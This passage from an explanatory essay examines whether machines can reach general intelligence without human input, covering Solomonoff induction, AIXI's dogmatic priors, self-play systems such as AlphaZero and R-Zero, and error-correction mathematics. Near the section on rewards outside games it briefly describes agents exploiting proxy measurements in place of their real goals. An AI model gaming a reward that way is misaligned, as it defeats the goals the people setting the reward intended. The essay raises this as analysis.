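It also sets a much higher standard than general intelligence requires. If the human brain is computable, then for every person there is also a computable sequence they can't learn to predict. Each sequence in the proof is built by simulating a particular predictor and doing the opposite of what it predicts, and there is no reason to expect most of nature to work that way. An opponent who could simulate the learner might produce such a sequence, but people would be vulnerable to that too. Legg points out that some very simple predictors can learn sequences far more complex than themselves. For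 instance, a program that looks for repeating blocks can learn a repeating block of a million random bits.

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg has argued that Solomonoff's theory does not escape Putnam's argument, because a universal learning machine was supposed to be a method that someone could carry out, and no one can carry out an incomputable method. This is a fair objection to calling the theory a universal machine. It doesn't show that a machine as general as a person is impossible, because that machine would not have to learn every computable sequence.

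### Whose idea of simplicity?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares two rules that both fit a run of ten zeros. One prints zeros forever, and the other prints ten zeros and then ones. The first rule takes a shorter program in Python, but one could design a universal machine on which the second is shorter, and a learner using that machine would predict a one next. The prior alone therefore does not establish that the zeros will probably continue.

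The usual reply is that the choice of universal machine matters less as data arrive. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length. If that program is c bits long, switching machines increases K by at most c and the bound on the total squared error by at most 0.35c. Even a bad choice that adds 1,000 bits to K raises the bound by no more than about 350 over an infinite sequence. On a short sequence, an extra error of 350 could ruin the predictions.

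Neth objects that this reply conflicts with the one about approximations. Different Solomonoff priors eventually agree, but different computable approximations to them don't always. Defenders therefore can't claim both that the choice of prior eventually stops mattering and that a machine can use the prior. Sterkenburg makes a related argument that the theory doesn't justify Ockham's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, because what it calls simplicity amounts to assuming that the data have a computable source.

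Both objections weaken the claim that the theory has solved the philosophical problem of induction, but they do less to weaken the theory's use in this argument. To become generally intelligent, a machine needs only a prior that lets it recover from its mistakes in the world it inhabits, not the uniquely correct one.

Human input can still enter through the reference machine. Solomonoff recommended building prior knowledge into it by giving short codes to concepts that the researcher expects to be useful. This lowers K and therefore the error, so the predictor needs fewer observations. But his theorem holds for every universal machine, so the error bound stays finite even when the machine is chosen without any knowledge of the data.

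### AIXI: a learner that acts

Unlike predictions, an agent's actions affect the data it receives, which changes the theory considerably. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method to an agent called AIXI. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI considers every program that could be producing the observations and rewards in response to its actions, again giving more weight to shorter programs. It chooses the action with the highest expected future reward, counting distant rewards less.

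AIXI takes its reward as given. The reward could come from a person or from a physical quantity such as the charge in a battery, but the theory doesn't explain how the agent could find out what it ought to want. The theory therefore leaves open whether machines need people to choose their goals.

AIXI is also much more sensitive to its prior than a predictor is. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it never tries. They use this to construct a "dogmatic prior" for any given policy, such as always taking the left-hand corridor. This prior puts about 99 per cent of its weight on a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. All other possibilities share the remaining one per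 cent.

Deviating then has an expected reward below 0.01, even if it would earn the maximum reward in every other world. So AIXI stays in the left-hand corridor as long as it expects more than 0.01 there. The hypothetical world looks completely normal to an agent that obeys, so nothing AIXI sees ever reduces that world's weight.

Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and its prior favours a policy that gets only every third bit right. It will keep earning an average of 1/3 per bit, when random guessing would earn 1/2. A Solomonoff predictor given the same sequence would soon predict nearly every bit correctly. AIXI also succeeds at this task if it maximises only the next reward, because future punishment then has no effect on its choices.

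Leike and Hutter conclude that no theorem like the one for prediction can show that the choice of machine is harmless for AIXI. Even a small difference between a good machine and a bad one can matter. If the threshold is 0.001 instead of 0.01, about ten extra bits are enough to run the good machine's programs on the dogmatic one. Ten bits would add at most 3.5 to a predictor's total error, but they can determine AIXI's behaviour for ever.

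This is the closest the theory comes to the permanent mistake Neely and Cole describe, but the reason for it is different from theirs. The false belief lasts because the agent avoids the one experiment that would refute it, and it would last even if no other belief depended on it. People have beliefs like this too, for example when someone never swims in a lake because of a rumour about it.

### Exploration and traps

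The obvious remedy is to make the agent try actions that do not look best, and two methods do this without human guidance. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), such additions can alleviate AIXI's failure to converge on the best behaviour. Leike and Hutter describe another agent, BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever universal machine it uses.

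Exploration can be very harmful, though. Suppose an agent faces two unmarked buttons, one of which ends all reward forever. Intelligence alone can't reveal which one, and an agent that tries everything will eventually press it. Leike and Hutter warn that BayesExp has to take actions it already expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward. It can also count as successful after falling into a trap, because no agent could do better from there.

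A stronger standard would require an agent's behaviour to converge on the best possible in every computable environment, not just on average over time. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no agent can meet it. This is a true theoretical impossibility, but it applies equally to people, machines trained by people and machines that learn alone. Human knowledge helps with the particular traps people know about, since someone who has seen what a button does can label it, but it would not help an agent in a place where no person had ever been.

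AIXI is also defined as separate from the world it acts on. Its hypotheses are worlds that a computer could at least approximate, but AIXI is not computable, so a world that contains AIXI is not among them. A real machine is part of the world it studies. Its processor heats the room, its owner can switch it off, and other agents may try to predict it while it predicts them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops a theory of learners in this position. Because of this difference, theorems about AIXI do not transfer directly to a robot, but that is no reason to think that adding human data would make them transfer.

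### Versions that a computer can run

Some relatives of Solomonoff's method are computable. Levin search looks for a program that solves a given problem, provided a computer can check the solution. It runs all programs in parallel and gives each program of ℓ bits about 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time. If some ℓ-bit program solves the problem in t steps, the search succeeds within roughly 2^ℓ × t steps. That is about a million times t for a 20-bit program and about 10³⁰ times t for a 100-bit program.

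Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior gives less weight to programs that take longer to run, which makes its predictions computable. Hutter's AIXItl restricts AIXI to programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. It performs at least as well as any agent within those limits that provably doesn't overestimate its own performance, but each decision takes about 2^l × t steps. AIXItl's behavior also depends on its prior, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "Gödel prior" that prevents it from ever acting.

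Searching through programs or rules has worked on small problems. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber reported a general program search that learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, for any number of discs. Zenil and colleagues gave several methods the first 16 bits of 48 hidden sequences and tested them on the next 64. A small neural network predicted 54.4 per cent of the bits correctly. A weighted vote of all the rules that fitted the data, with shorter rules counting more, reached 65.4 per cent, but a vote that counted every fitting rule equally reached 74.8 per cent. Searching through explicit rules helped, but preferring short ones did not, at least in the description language the researchers had chosen.

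The factor of 2^l is a practical limit, as in the travelling salesman problem. It makes it impractical to find a large intelligent program by trying programs in order of length, but it doesn't rule out more efficient search methods.

### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Some researchers think large neural networks are already such a method. Wan and Mei argue in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's prior. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it, since likely words need only short codes. The compressed text, together with the model and a decoder, is a program that prints the original. As the model's predictions improve, these programs get shorter, so their total weight in the prior rises.

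Zenil and colleagues accept the construction but not the conclusion. The programs built from one model are only some of the programs that print the text, so their total weight is a lower bound on M(x) and may be far below it. In a later paper, Wan and Mei explicitly assume that this weight is close to M(x). Zenil and colleagues also point out that the usual training objective rewards a model for matching its data and does not favor short programs. They allow that a network might still learn something like Solomonoff's method, which others have tried to achieve by training networks on the output of random programs.

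To test this, they used 26 versions of openly available language models with 0.8 billion to 35 billion parameters. They defined 177,591 simple rules for producing sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, such as repeating a block or calculating each digit from the previous two. They then had the models predict the next digit.

The main test, which used dominance, compared language models with the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, a simple predictor that counts how often each digit has appeared and ignores all other patterns. A mixture that gives this code a weight of one tenth cannot fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it on any sequence. After 24 digits of each model's worst sequence, the best language model was 4.5 bits behind the code, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128.

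On longer sequences of up to 256 digits, the three models nearest the limit levelled off at about 7 to 13 bits, while three others kept falling further behind. In a separate test, every model gave some probability to continuations that none of the 177,591 rules could produce.

The figure of 3.32 bits is a harsh standard because it comes from giving the code a weight of one tenth. Solomonoff's prior would give the code a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length of its shortest program, and on an ordinary machine K would be more than 3.32 bits. An exact Solomonoff learner might therefore fail this test too. The models that levelled off behaved as a mixture that gave the code a smaller weight would. The models that kept falling behind are better evidence against the claim, though 256 digits cannot show that this would continue forever.

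The results also depended on how Zenil and colleagues presented the digits. On a measure of how strongly models favour simple rules, larger models in one family appeared closer to Solomonoff's weighting, while larger models in another appeared further from it. Putting a space after each digit removed much of the trend in the first family. The researchers also ignored any probability a model gave to symbols other than the three digits, which for one model was up to 83 per cent of the total. They conclude that they have not established an effect of size, and they limit their claims to the models, rules and format they tested.

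*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) may offer a cleaner comparison. It uses a language of five instructions and runs every program up to a maximum length, so the ideal prediction is known exactly. It calculates one version of this prediction that weights programs by length alone and another, following Levin, that also penalises running time. Exact references of this kind have to stay small, since there are already almost ten million programs ten instructions long.

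For now, Solomonoff's error bound guarantees nothing about any existing language model. Even a model that passed these tests would not show that a machine can learn without people, because language models get most of their knowledge from human text. Systems that learn from their own experience would provide better evidence.

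## The case from learning by experience: systems built to do without human data

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that AI agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from the consequences of their own actions. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn by trial and error. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Neely and Cole argue that a machine without people would have nothing to check itself against, but on Silver and Sutton's view it could check itself against the world, which they consider a better check than human opinion.

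### What experience would replace

Silver and Sutton think that imitating people limits how much an agent can learn. They suggest that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these ways of thinking by running experiments. An agent that can't run experiments, they argue, becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

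Human judges also limit what an agent can learn. If an expert scores an agent's plans before anyone tries them, the agent cannot learn that a plan the expert disliked would have worked. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which measure the results of an action. Someone who rates a cake from its recipe is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted supplies a grounded reward. Silver and Sutton don't object to people being involved. They point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, although people are part of that experience.

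In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton leave room for some human input. They describe machines learning "predominantly" from experience, and one of their examples, the theorem-proving program AlphaProof, started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians. Their argument that human data imposes a ceiling is about surpassing people, whereas most definitions of AGI only require matching them, and they accept that imitation can make a machine competent at many tasks. The part of their case that matters for the impossibility claim is that experience can do what human data does now.

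Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that giving a machine existing human knowledge doesn't address the field's most important problem, which is how a machine could work out solutions on its own, Physics World reported. Sutton illustrates the alternative with a video of an infant crawling around and examining toys, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). The infant is an imperfect example of learning from experience alone, because it is born with an evolved brain and other people provided the toys.

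### How reinforcement learning works

A reinforcement learner, like AIXI, is an agent that takes actions and receives observations and rewards. It tries to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that yields the most reward over time. Because an action may bring reward only much later, many agents also estimate the value of each situation, which is the total reward they can expect from then on.

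Temporal difference learning, which Sutton developed in the 1980s, improves these estimates after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the situation the agent has just left, s′ the one it has reached, r the reward it received on the way, and α a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the correction.

Suppose a robot repeatedly rolls from square A to square B and then to a charger, where it earns a reward of 1. The correct value of both squares is 1, but the robot starts with an estimate of 0 for A and 5 for B, and α is a half. On the first trip it gets no reward for moving from A to B, but its estimate for A still rises to 2.5 because its estimate for B is so high. The mistake about B has spread to A, as Neely and Cole fear. Then the robot reaches the charger and gets 1, and its estimate for B drops from 5 to 3. After ten trips both estimates are within 0.04 of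 the correct value. The robot needed no one to tell it that it was wrong about B, because the charger gave the same reward of 1 whatever the robot had predicted.

The method works only if the agent sometimes gets a reward. An agent that tries random codes on a ten-digit lock will open it about once in ten billion attempts, and until then every attempt looks equally bad. Games between two players can avoid this problem.

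### Self-play

In self-play, a program plays both sides of a game and learns from the results. Even two players who move at random will usually produce a winner, so the program can learn from the first game onwards. As the program improves, so does its opponent, and the games stay hard enough for it to keep learning.

AlphaGo learned partly from games between human experts. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, learned only from self-play. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none, and after 40 days it was stronger than every earlier version. The researchers also trained the same kind of network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

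Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to other games with a program called AlphaZero. It works as follows:

1. A neural network with random settings takes a board position and returns a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v.
2. Before each move, the program tries out many continuations. It favours moves that the network considers likely or promising, and moves that it has not examined much. The share of attention each move ends up with gives a second, better set of probabilities, π.
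3. The program picks moves for both sides using π until the game ends.
4. The rules determine the result, z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
5. Training adjusts the network so that v moves towards z and p towards π. The next games use the adjusted network.

The quantity that training reduces is

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ,

plus a small penalty for large settings. If the network forecast 0.8, a near-certain win, and the player lost, the first term is 3.24. A forecast of −0.8 would have cost only 0.04.

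The second term makes the network imitate π, which comes from the program itself. The network improves because the search in step 2, which runs before each move, makes π better than the network's own first guess. Without that extra computation, the network would only be copying its own output and would not improve. Step 4 provides a check by using the actual winner of the game, regardless of how confident the program was in its position.

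AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and 64 to train the network. It overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours and the shogi program Elmo after less than two. (Shogi is Japanese chess.) The trained versions then played 100 games against each opponent:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
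| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days | 60 | 0 | 40 |

Chess programmers complained that Stockfish had played under unfavourable settings, with a fixed minute per move and little memory. In a longer match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six, so the result did not depend on those settings. AlphaZero also independently discovered the 12 most common human openings.

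AlphaZero is a clear counterexample to the idea that a machine without human examples must be overwhelmed by its own mistakes. It began with random play, made millions of errors and learned from their consequences. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, so although the learning method was general, each trained player could play only one game. They also knew that the network design suited Go, whose rules are the same everywhere on the board, though it worked in chess and shogi too, where it fits less well. AlphaZero also played about 44 million games of chess in nine hours, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years.

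Self-play can also leave errors in place. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned by self-play. Their program was a poor Go player, but it beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games, largely by capturing ring-shaped groups of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe. An amateur then learned the method and used it successfully without a computer. Self-play had not corrected the error because both copies of KataGo shared it and rarely reached the positions where the rules of Go would have exposed it. An unfamiliar opponent revealed the error, also without using human games, although people had decided to look for weaknesses.

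### Learning the rules, and learning how to learn

AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to look ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes a successor, MuZero, that learns its own model for planning. It turns its observations into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and learns how this state changes with each action. The hidden state has to predict only what planning requires (the reward, the value of the position and the move to choose), so it need not resemble a board. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play at Go, chess and shogi, and it set new records on a collection of Atari video games, where its planner was given no rules.

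MuZero still played real games, whose rules determined the legal moves and the results. People had removed the rules from the system but left them in its environment, which is also how most animals encounter the laws of physics.

A later version of Dreamer, the algorithm that taught the robot arm to move balls between bins, was tested on Minecraft, an open-ended game of exploring and building. In 2025 its developers reported that it had learned to find diamonds in the game without watching any human play. The same settings worked on more than 150 other tasks. But the researchers broke the goal down, rewarding Dreamer for each of twelve milestones, from collecting a log to mining the diamond. An agent rewarded only for the diamond would have faced something like the ten-digit lock.

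Junhyuk Oh, Gregory Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind addressed another human contribution, the rule by which an agent learns. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), they had many agents play games while a second network determined how each agent changed after each experience. They adjusted this network so that the agents it trained scored higher. The resulting rule, learned from 57 Atari games, beat every human-designed rule on those games, including MuZero's. A version trained on more games also did well on benchmarks it had never encountered.

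The newsletter onepercentrule summed this up as an AI that invents better AI, which goes a little far, since people chose the games, wrote the procedure that adjusted the second network, and decided that higher scores were better. But the result does weaken the argument that people must fully design how a machine learns. They can supply a crude method for improving a learning rule, and the system can develop much of the rule from experience.

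### Reasoning models and "zero data"

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a language model without first showing it worked solutions. The model wrote a group of solutions to each mathematics or programming problem, and a program rewarded correct final answers and use of the required format. Training then made solutions that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, the average reward for correctness is 0.25, and the push toward each correct solution is about three times as strong as the push against each wrong one.

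The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6 per cent to 71 per cent. DeepSeek said that it had only supplied the right incentives and that the model had developed its own strategies. Silver and Sutton quote this comment with approval.

The "zero" in the name refers to the lack of worked solutions. People had collected the problems and the correct answers. More importantly, the starting model had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, much of it written by people.

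*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, removed the human-made problems as well. A single model plays two parts. As proposer, it writes a short program with an input, then hides the output, the input or the program. As solver, it has to work out what is missing. A computer runs the code to check the answer. The proposer gets no reward for a task that the solver always or never gets right. Otherwise, its reward rises with the solver's failure rate, which favours tasks that are hard but possible. The only example the researchers provided was a program that returns its input unchanged. With this method, a model with seven billion parameters improved its average score on tests of programming and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4, slightly better than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems.

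*R-Zero* (2025), by Huang, Yu and colleagues, also does without the computer check on answers. One copy of a model sets questions, another answers each one several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. A model with four billion parameters gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests.

If nothing outside the model checks the answers, that gain can come from majority voting, which reinforces whichever answer the model already gives most often. Take the model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 30 per cent of its answers and Canberra in the rest. A majority of eleven answers will be Canberra about 92 per cent of the time, so training on the majority removes most of the error. But if the model names Sydney 70 per cent of the time, the same procedure makes it wrong more often. In R-Zero, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79 to 63 per cent over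 three rounds as the questions got harder, and the models' performance eventually declined, as one would expect of a nearly closed loop.

All three systems depend heavily on the text their models were trained on beforehand. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this earlier training can matter. It describes a mathematics model from the Qwen family that was trained with rewards assigned at random. The model's score on a standard test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 when the rewards were for correct answers. The random rewards brought out a habit the model already had, apparently working through problems in the style of computer code, and taught it no mathematics. Models from other families gained little or nothing. The finding doesn't show that rewards never matter, but it is good reason to distrust claims about learning from zero that rest on one family of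 models.

Training a model on a large amount of text first gives it a practical way to earn its early rewards. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a network with random settings has about one chance in 10⁵⁰ of writing any particular ten-token answer, so in practice it would never earn its first reward. DeepSeek's model could already solve some of the problems, so it earned rewards it could learn from. A learner without human text would need to start with tasks easy enough to solve by luck and then move on to harder ones, a progression that self-play provides in Go.

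### What people supplied

Here is what each system received from people. "World" means the rules or surroundings that determine what follows from an action.

| System | Human-made data | World | Goal | Architecture and learning method | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | None | Rules of the game, also given to the planner | Winning | Human design | None |
| MuZero | None | Rules of the game, not given to the planner | Winning or game score | Human design | None |
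| Dreamer in Minecraft | None | A commercial game | Twelve milestones | Human design | None |
| Oh and colleagues' learning rule | None | Video games | Game score | Human design, except for much of the learning rule | None |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Problems with answers | Programs that check answers | Correct answers in a set format | Human design | Yes, largely from human text |
| Absolute Zero | One trivial program | A programming language | Solving tasks and setting hard ones | Human design | Yes, largely from human text |
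| R-Zero | None added | A majority vote | Agreement with the majority | Human design | Yes, largely from human text |

The last column divides the systems into two groups. Those without a pretrained model learned without human data, but each trained agent can do only one task or a few closely related ones. The systems in the bottom three rows can discuss history and write letters, but they learned to do so from people. No system in the table acquired that breadth without human data.

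This is the best empirical support Neely and Cole could cite, but it is weak evidence of impossibility. According to Silver and Sutton, AI researchers largely abandoned learning from experience once human text offered a quick route to general-purpose systems. If so, few people have seriously tried to build general-purpose systems without human text, and the gap in the table partly reflects where researchers put their effort.

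### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind at the start of 2026 to try this. He was already known as one of reinforcement learning's most dogmatic proponents, according to Fortune (2026). His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, which Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, calls the largest seed investment ever in Europe. Investors valued the company at $5 billion. Its new senior staff include Oh, who worked on the discovered learning rule and will run reinforcement learning there. In June the company chose Google Cloud for its computing power, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

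The company aims to build a "superlearner", which Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe as a system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs. It would have no pretraining and no human examples to imitate. Huang and Lin work for Sequoia, one of the company's investors, so they are describing what they hope it will build. Constantin (2026), in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, noted in September that the company had no product. It does not appear to have published any research results by early December either. The funding shows only that some investors think the idea is plausible.

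Even complete success would leave some human input in place. Constantin reports that the agents are to learn by acting in simulated worlds, which people have to build. Kahn explains that in reinforcement learning, the person who trains the model also sets the reward. A superlearner would refute the claim that general intelligence needs human-made data. It would also refute the cascade argument, because no person would be filtering what the machine learned. But it would not refute the claim that general intelligence needs human input if the simulator and the reward count as input. Under that definition, a machine without human input would need an environment and a goal that did not come from people.

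### Where the score comes from outside games

The record of reinforcement learning comes almost entirely from tasks with a clear score, such as Go, rather than those whose results people can dispute, such as writing an essay, sustaining a marriage or conducting foreign policy. Silver and Sutton admit that earlier agents "did not leap the gap" from simulations with exact rewards to open-ended reality.

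They answer that the world is full of things to measure, such as cost, exam results, energy consumption, hunger and carbon dioxide levels. A user who wanted to get fitter could have an assistant whose reward combined heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken.

A measurement is rarely the same as the goal it stands for. Some drugs slow the heart without improving fitness, and a step counter worn by a dog still records steps. An agent that searches hard for reward is likely to find such shortcuts. Silver and Sutton propose letting users say whether they are satisfied and adjusting the reward accordingly, so that "a small amount of human data may facilitate a large amount of autonomous learning". This is sensible, but it means people are again supplying the goal. Silver and Sutton also concede that agents acting on their own for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene, so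 there may be good reasons to keep humans involved even if a machine could learn without them.

However, a machine could be generally intelligent without being useful to people, since it could become very capable in pursuit of a goal nobody would have chosen for it. Silver, Sutton and two colleagues argued in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that maximising even a simple reward in a rich enough environment could produce general intelligence. For example, a squirrel that only wants food still has to see, climb, remember where it buried its nuts and watch other squirrels. If they are right, a machine could become intelligent without an agreed score for essays, because it needs only some reward and an environment that makes the reward hard to get.

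That remains a hypothesis. AlphaZero maximised a simple reward very well but learned only a board game, because its environment contained nothing else to learn. Whether maximising a reward could produce general intelligence therefore depends on the environment, and on whether a simulated one can be rich enough.

### A world too big for a simulator

Sutton doubts that it can. He and a former student, Khurram Javed, have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises their "big world hypothesis" as the claim that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator. On this view, an agent's beliefs are approximations, and it has to keep updating them for as long as it operates. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". Silver, who announced the era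 of experience with Sutton, has since taken a different approach and is training his agents in simulators.

Simulation can work even for very large problems. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far more than any agent could visit, but a short program reproduces the game exactly, so what an agent learns in simulated Go is true of real Go. Nobody has a short program that reproduces a kitchen. A simulated kitchen leaves out details such as a loose floor tile or a cat, and an agent that trains in it long enough will learn the simulator's mistakes too. Neely and Cole raise this objection to simulated evolution, and it is a good objection when the machine never leaves the simulator.

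But the hypothesis supports their conclusion only if human input is the only remedy. Sutton's remedy is to let the agent keep learning in the real kitchen. The world is also too large for people to represent fully, so their beliefs and the data they produce are approximations too.

Learning from real experience takes time. AlphaZero played more than a thousand games of chess a second in training, but a robot has to wait for a cup to fall, and Silver and Sutton note that a new drug will still need lengthy trials. An agent that learns for years also has to keep what it has learned. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they acquire new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and after long training they can become worse at learning anything new. Sutton helped to develop an algorithm that keeps resetting a few little-used parts of the network to random values, and he says that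 forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind it. The convincing test would be an agent that kept learning unrelated tasks in the physical world for years, but nobody has built one yet.

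## Whether errors must compound

Neely and Cole's cascade argument depends on early mistakes producing more and more later ones. In 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun popularised a similar calculation with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, basing each on the ones before it. If it makes a mistake with probability e at each step, its chance of completing n steps without one is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent, that chance is about 37 per cent for 100 steps and 0.004 per cent for 1,000.

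The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on four assumptions. The error rate is the same at every step, the errors are independent, any error ruins the result, and the model never repairs one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to calculate how long a task a model can complete with a given probability of success, s:

n = ln s / ln(1 − e)

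Under this pessimistic model, a system has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps at an error rate of 1 per cent, 693 steps at 0.1 per cent and 6,931 steps at 0.01 per cent. The model therefore sets no fixed limit on the length of a task unless there is some error rate above zero that no design could get below.

### How much of an error survives

A more general model allows for repair:

error(t+1) = c × error(t) + d

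Each step multiplies the existing error by c and adds a new error d. If c is below 1, the error settles at d/(1 − c). If c is 1, it grows by d at every step, and if c is above 1, it grows exponentially.

Suppose a ship's crew estimates its position from speed and heading, and this adds a kilometre of error every hour, always in the same direction. Without any checks, c is 1 and the ship is 100 kilometres off after 100 hours. If the crew uses an hourly bearing on a mountain to remove half of the existing error, c is 0.5 and the error never exceeds two kilometres. But if a wrong position leads the crew to allow for the wrong currents, and this makes the existing error 10 per cent larger each hour, c is 1.1 and the formula gives an error of about 138,000 kilometres after 100 hours.

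LeCun's calculation in effect sets c to 1, because it assumes that a mistake never goes away. The cascade argument holds only if c is at least 1 for every possible learner, and some learners have a lower c. The robot that overestimated the value of square B halved its error on every trip to the charger, so its c was 0.5. Solomonoff's ideal predictor has a finite total error.

For the same task, c can also depend on how a system does it. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict the result of a series of actions in text-based environments. One version predicted the state after each action and used that prediction as the input for the next. Another went through all the actions in a single pass and listed only what each one changed. When they inserted a made-up fact into the starting state, the first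 version kept carrying it forward, while in the second its effect faded.

### Catching errors before they spread

Adding a checker changes LeCun's figures considerably. Suppose a system still makes a mistake in 1 per cent of its steps, but a checker catches 99 per cent of the mistakes and the system then tries again. A mistake gets through in about one step in 10,000, so the system completes 1,000 steps without a mistake about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 0.004 per cent without the checker.

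If the checker also wrongly rejects a tenth of the correct steps, the system needs about 12 per cent more attempts, but the final error rate hardly changes. Missed errors matter more. A checker with a fixed miss rate only delays the decline in the chance of success, which is back down to about 37 per cent at 10,000 steps. A second checker that independently caught 99 per cent of the remaining mistakes would give a million steps about the same chance of success as 10,000 steps with one checker.

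This calculation assumes that a checker exists. It does not show that a learner could have one without people, but the cascade argument needs a reason to believe that the learner has none.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Errors can also shrink without a checker if a machine does the same work several times. The mathematician John von Neumann studied this in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952, published in 1956), when computers contained thousands of vacuum tubes that could fail.

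Von Neumann began with a case in which errors do accumulate. A simple memory cell stores a value by feeding its output back into itself. If it fails with probability ε in each cycle, the chance that it still holds the right value after s cycles is

½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ.

With a failure rate of 1 per cent per cycle, the chance of a correct result after 100 cycles is 57 per cent, hardly better than tossing a coin. Von Neumann concluded that long chains of operations become useless "unless some control mechanism prevents the accumulation of these basic errors".

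One such mechanism is a vote. Three copies of a machine receive the same input, and a voting component returns whatever at least two of them output. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The voting component also fails with probability ε, so the error rate after the vote is

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If the copies are wrong 5 per cent of the time and the voting component 1 per cent, the result is wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time. Tripling the whole arrangement and voting again reduces this to about 1.1 per cent, and with further rounds it settles at 1.03 per cent. In the recurrence, each vote removes most of the existing error and adds a little of its own.

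The method works only if the components' error rate, ε, is less than 1/6. Repeated voting then brings any starting error rate below a half to a stable level that is also below a half. If ε is 1/6 or more, each round of voting brings the result closer to a coin toss.

Real computation is harder than copying a value, because a component's inputs often differ from one another even when nothing has gone wrong. Von Neumann's first design for a complete machine tolerated a failure rate of only 0.73 per cent and needed roughly three times as many components for each additional step in a chain of operations. He estimated that a chain of 160 steps would need more components than there are electrons in the universe.

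A second design, called multiplexing, needed far fewer components. It replaces each wire with a bundle of wires, which means "yes" if at least 93 per cent of them are on and "no" if at most 7 per cent are. After each operation, a restoring stage shuffles the wires and recombines them in small groups, which brings the bundle back towards all on or all off. This works if components fail less than about 1.07 per cent of the time. If they fail 0.5 per cent of the time, the chance that an operation malfunctions is about 3 per cent with 1,000 wires per bundle and less than one in a billion with 10,000.

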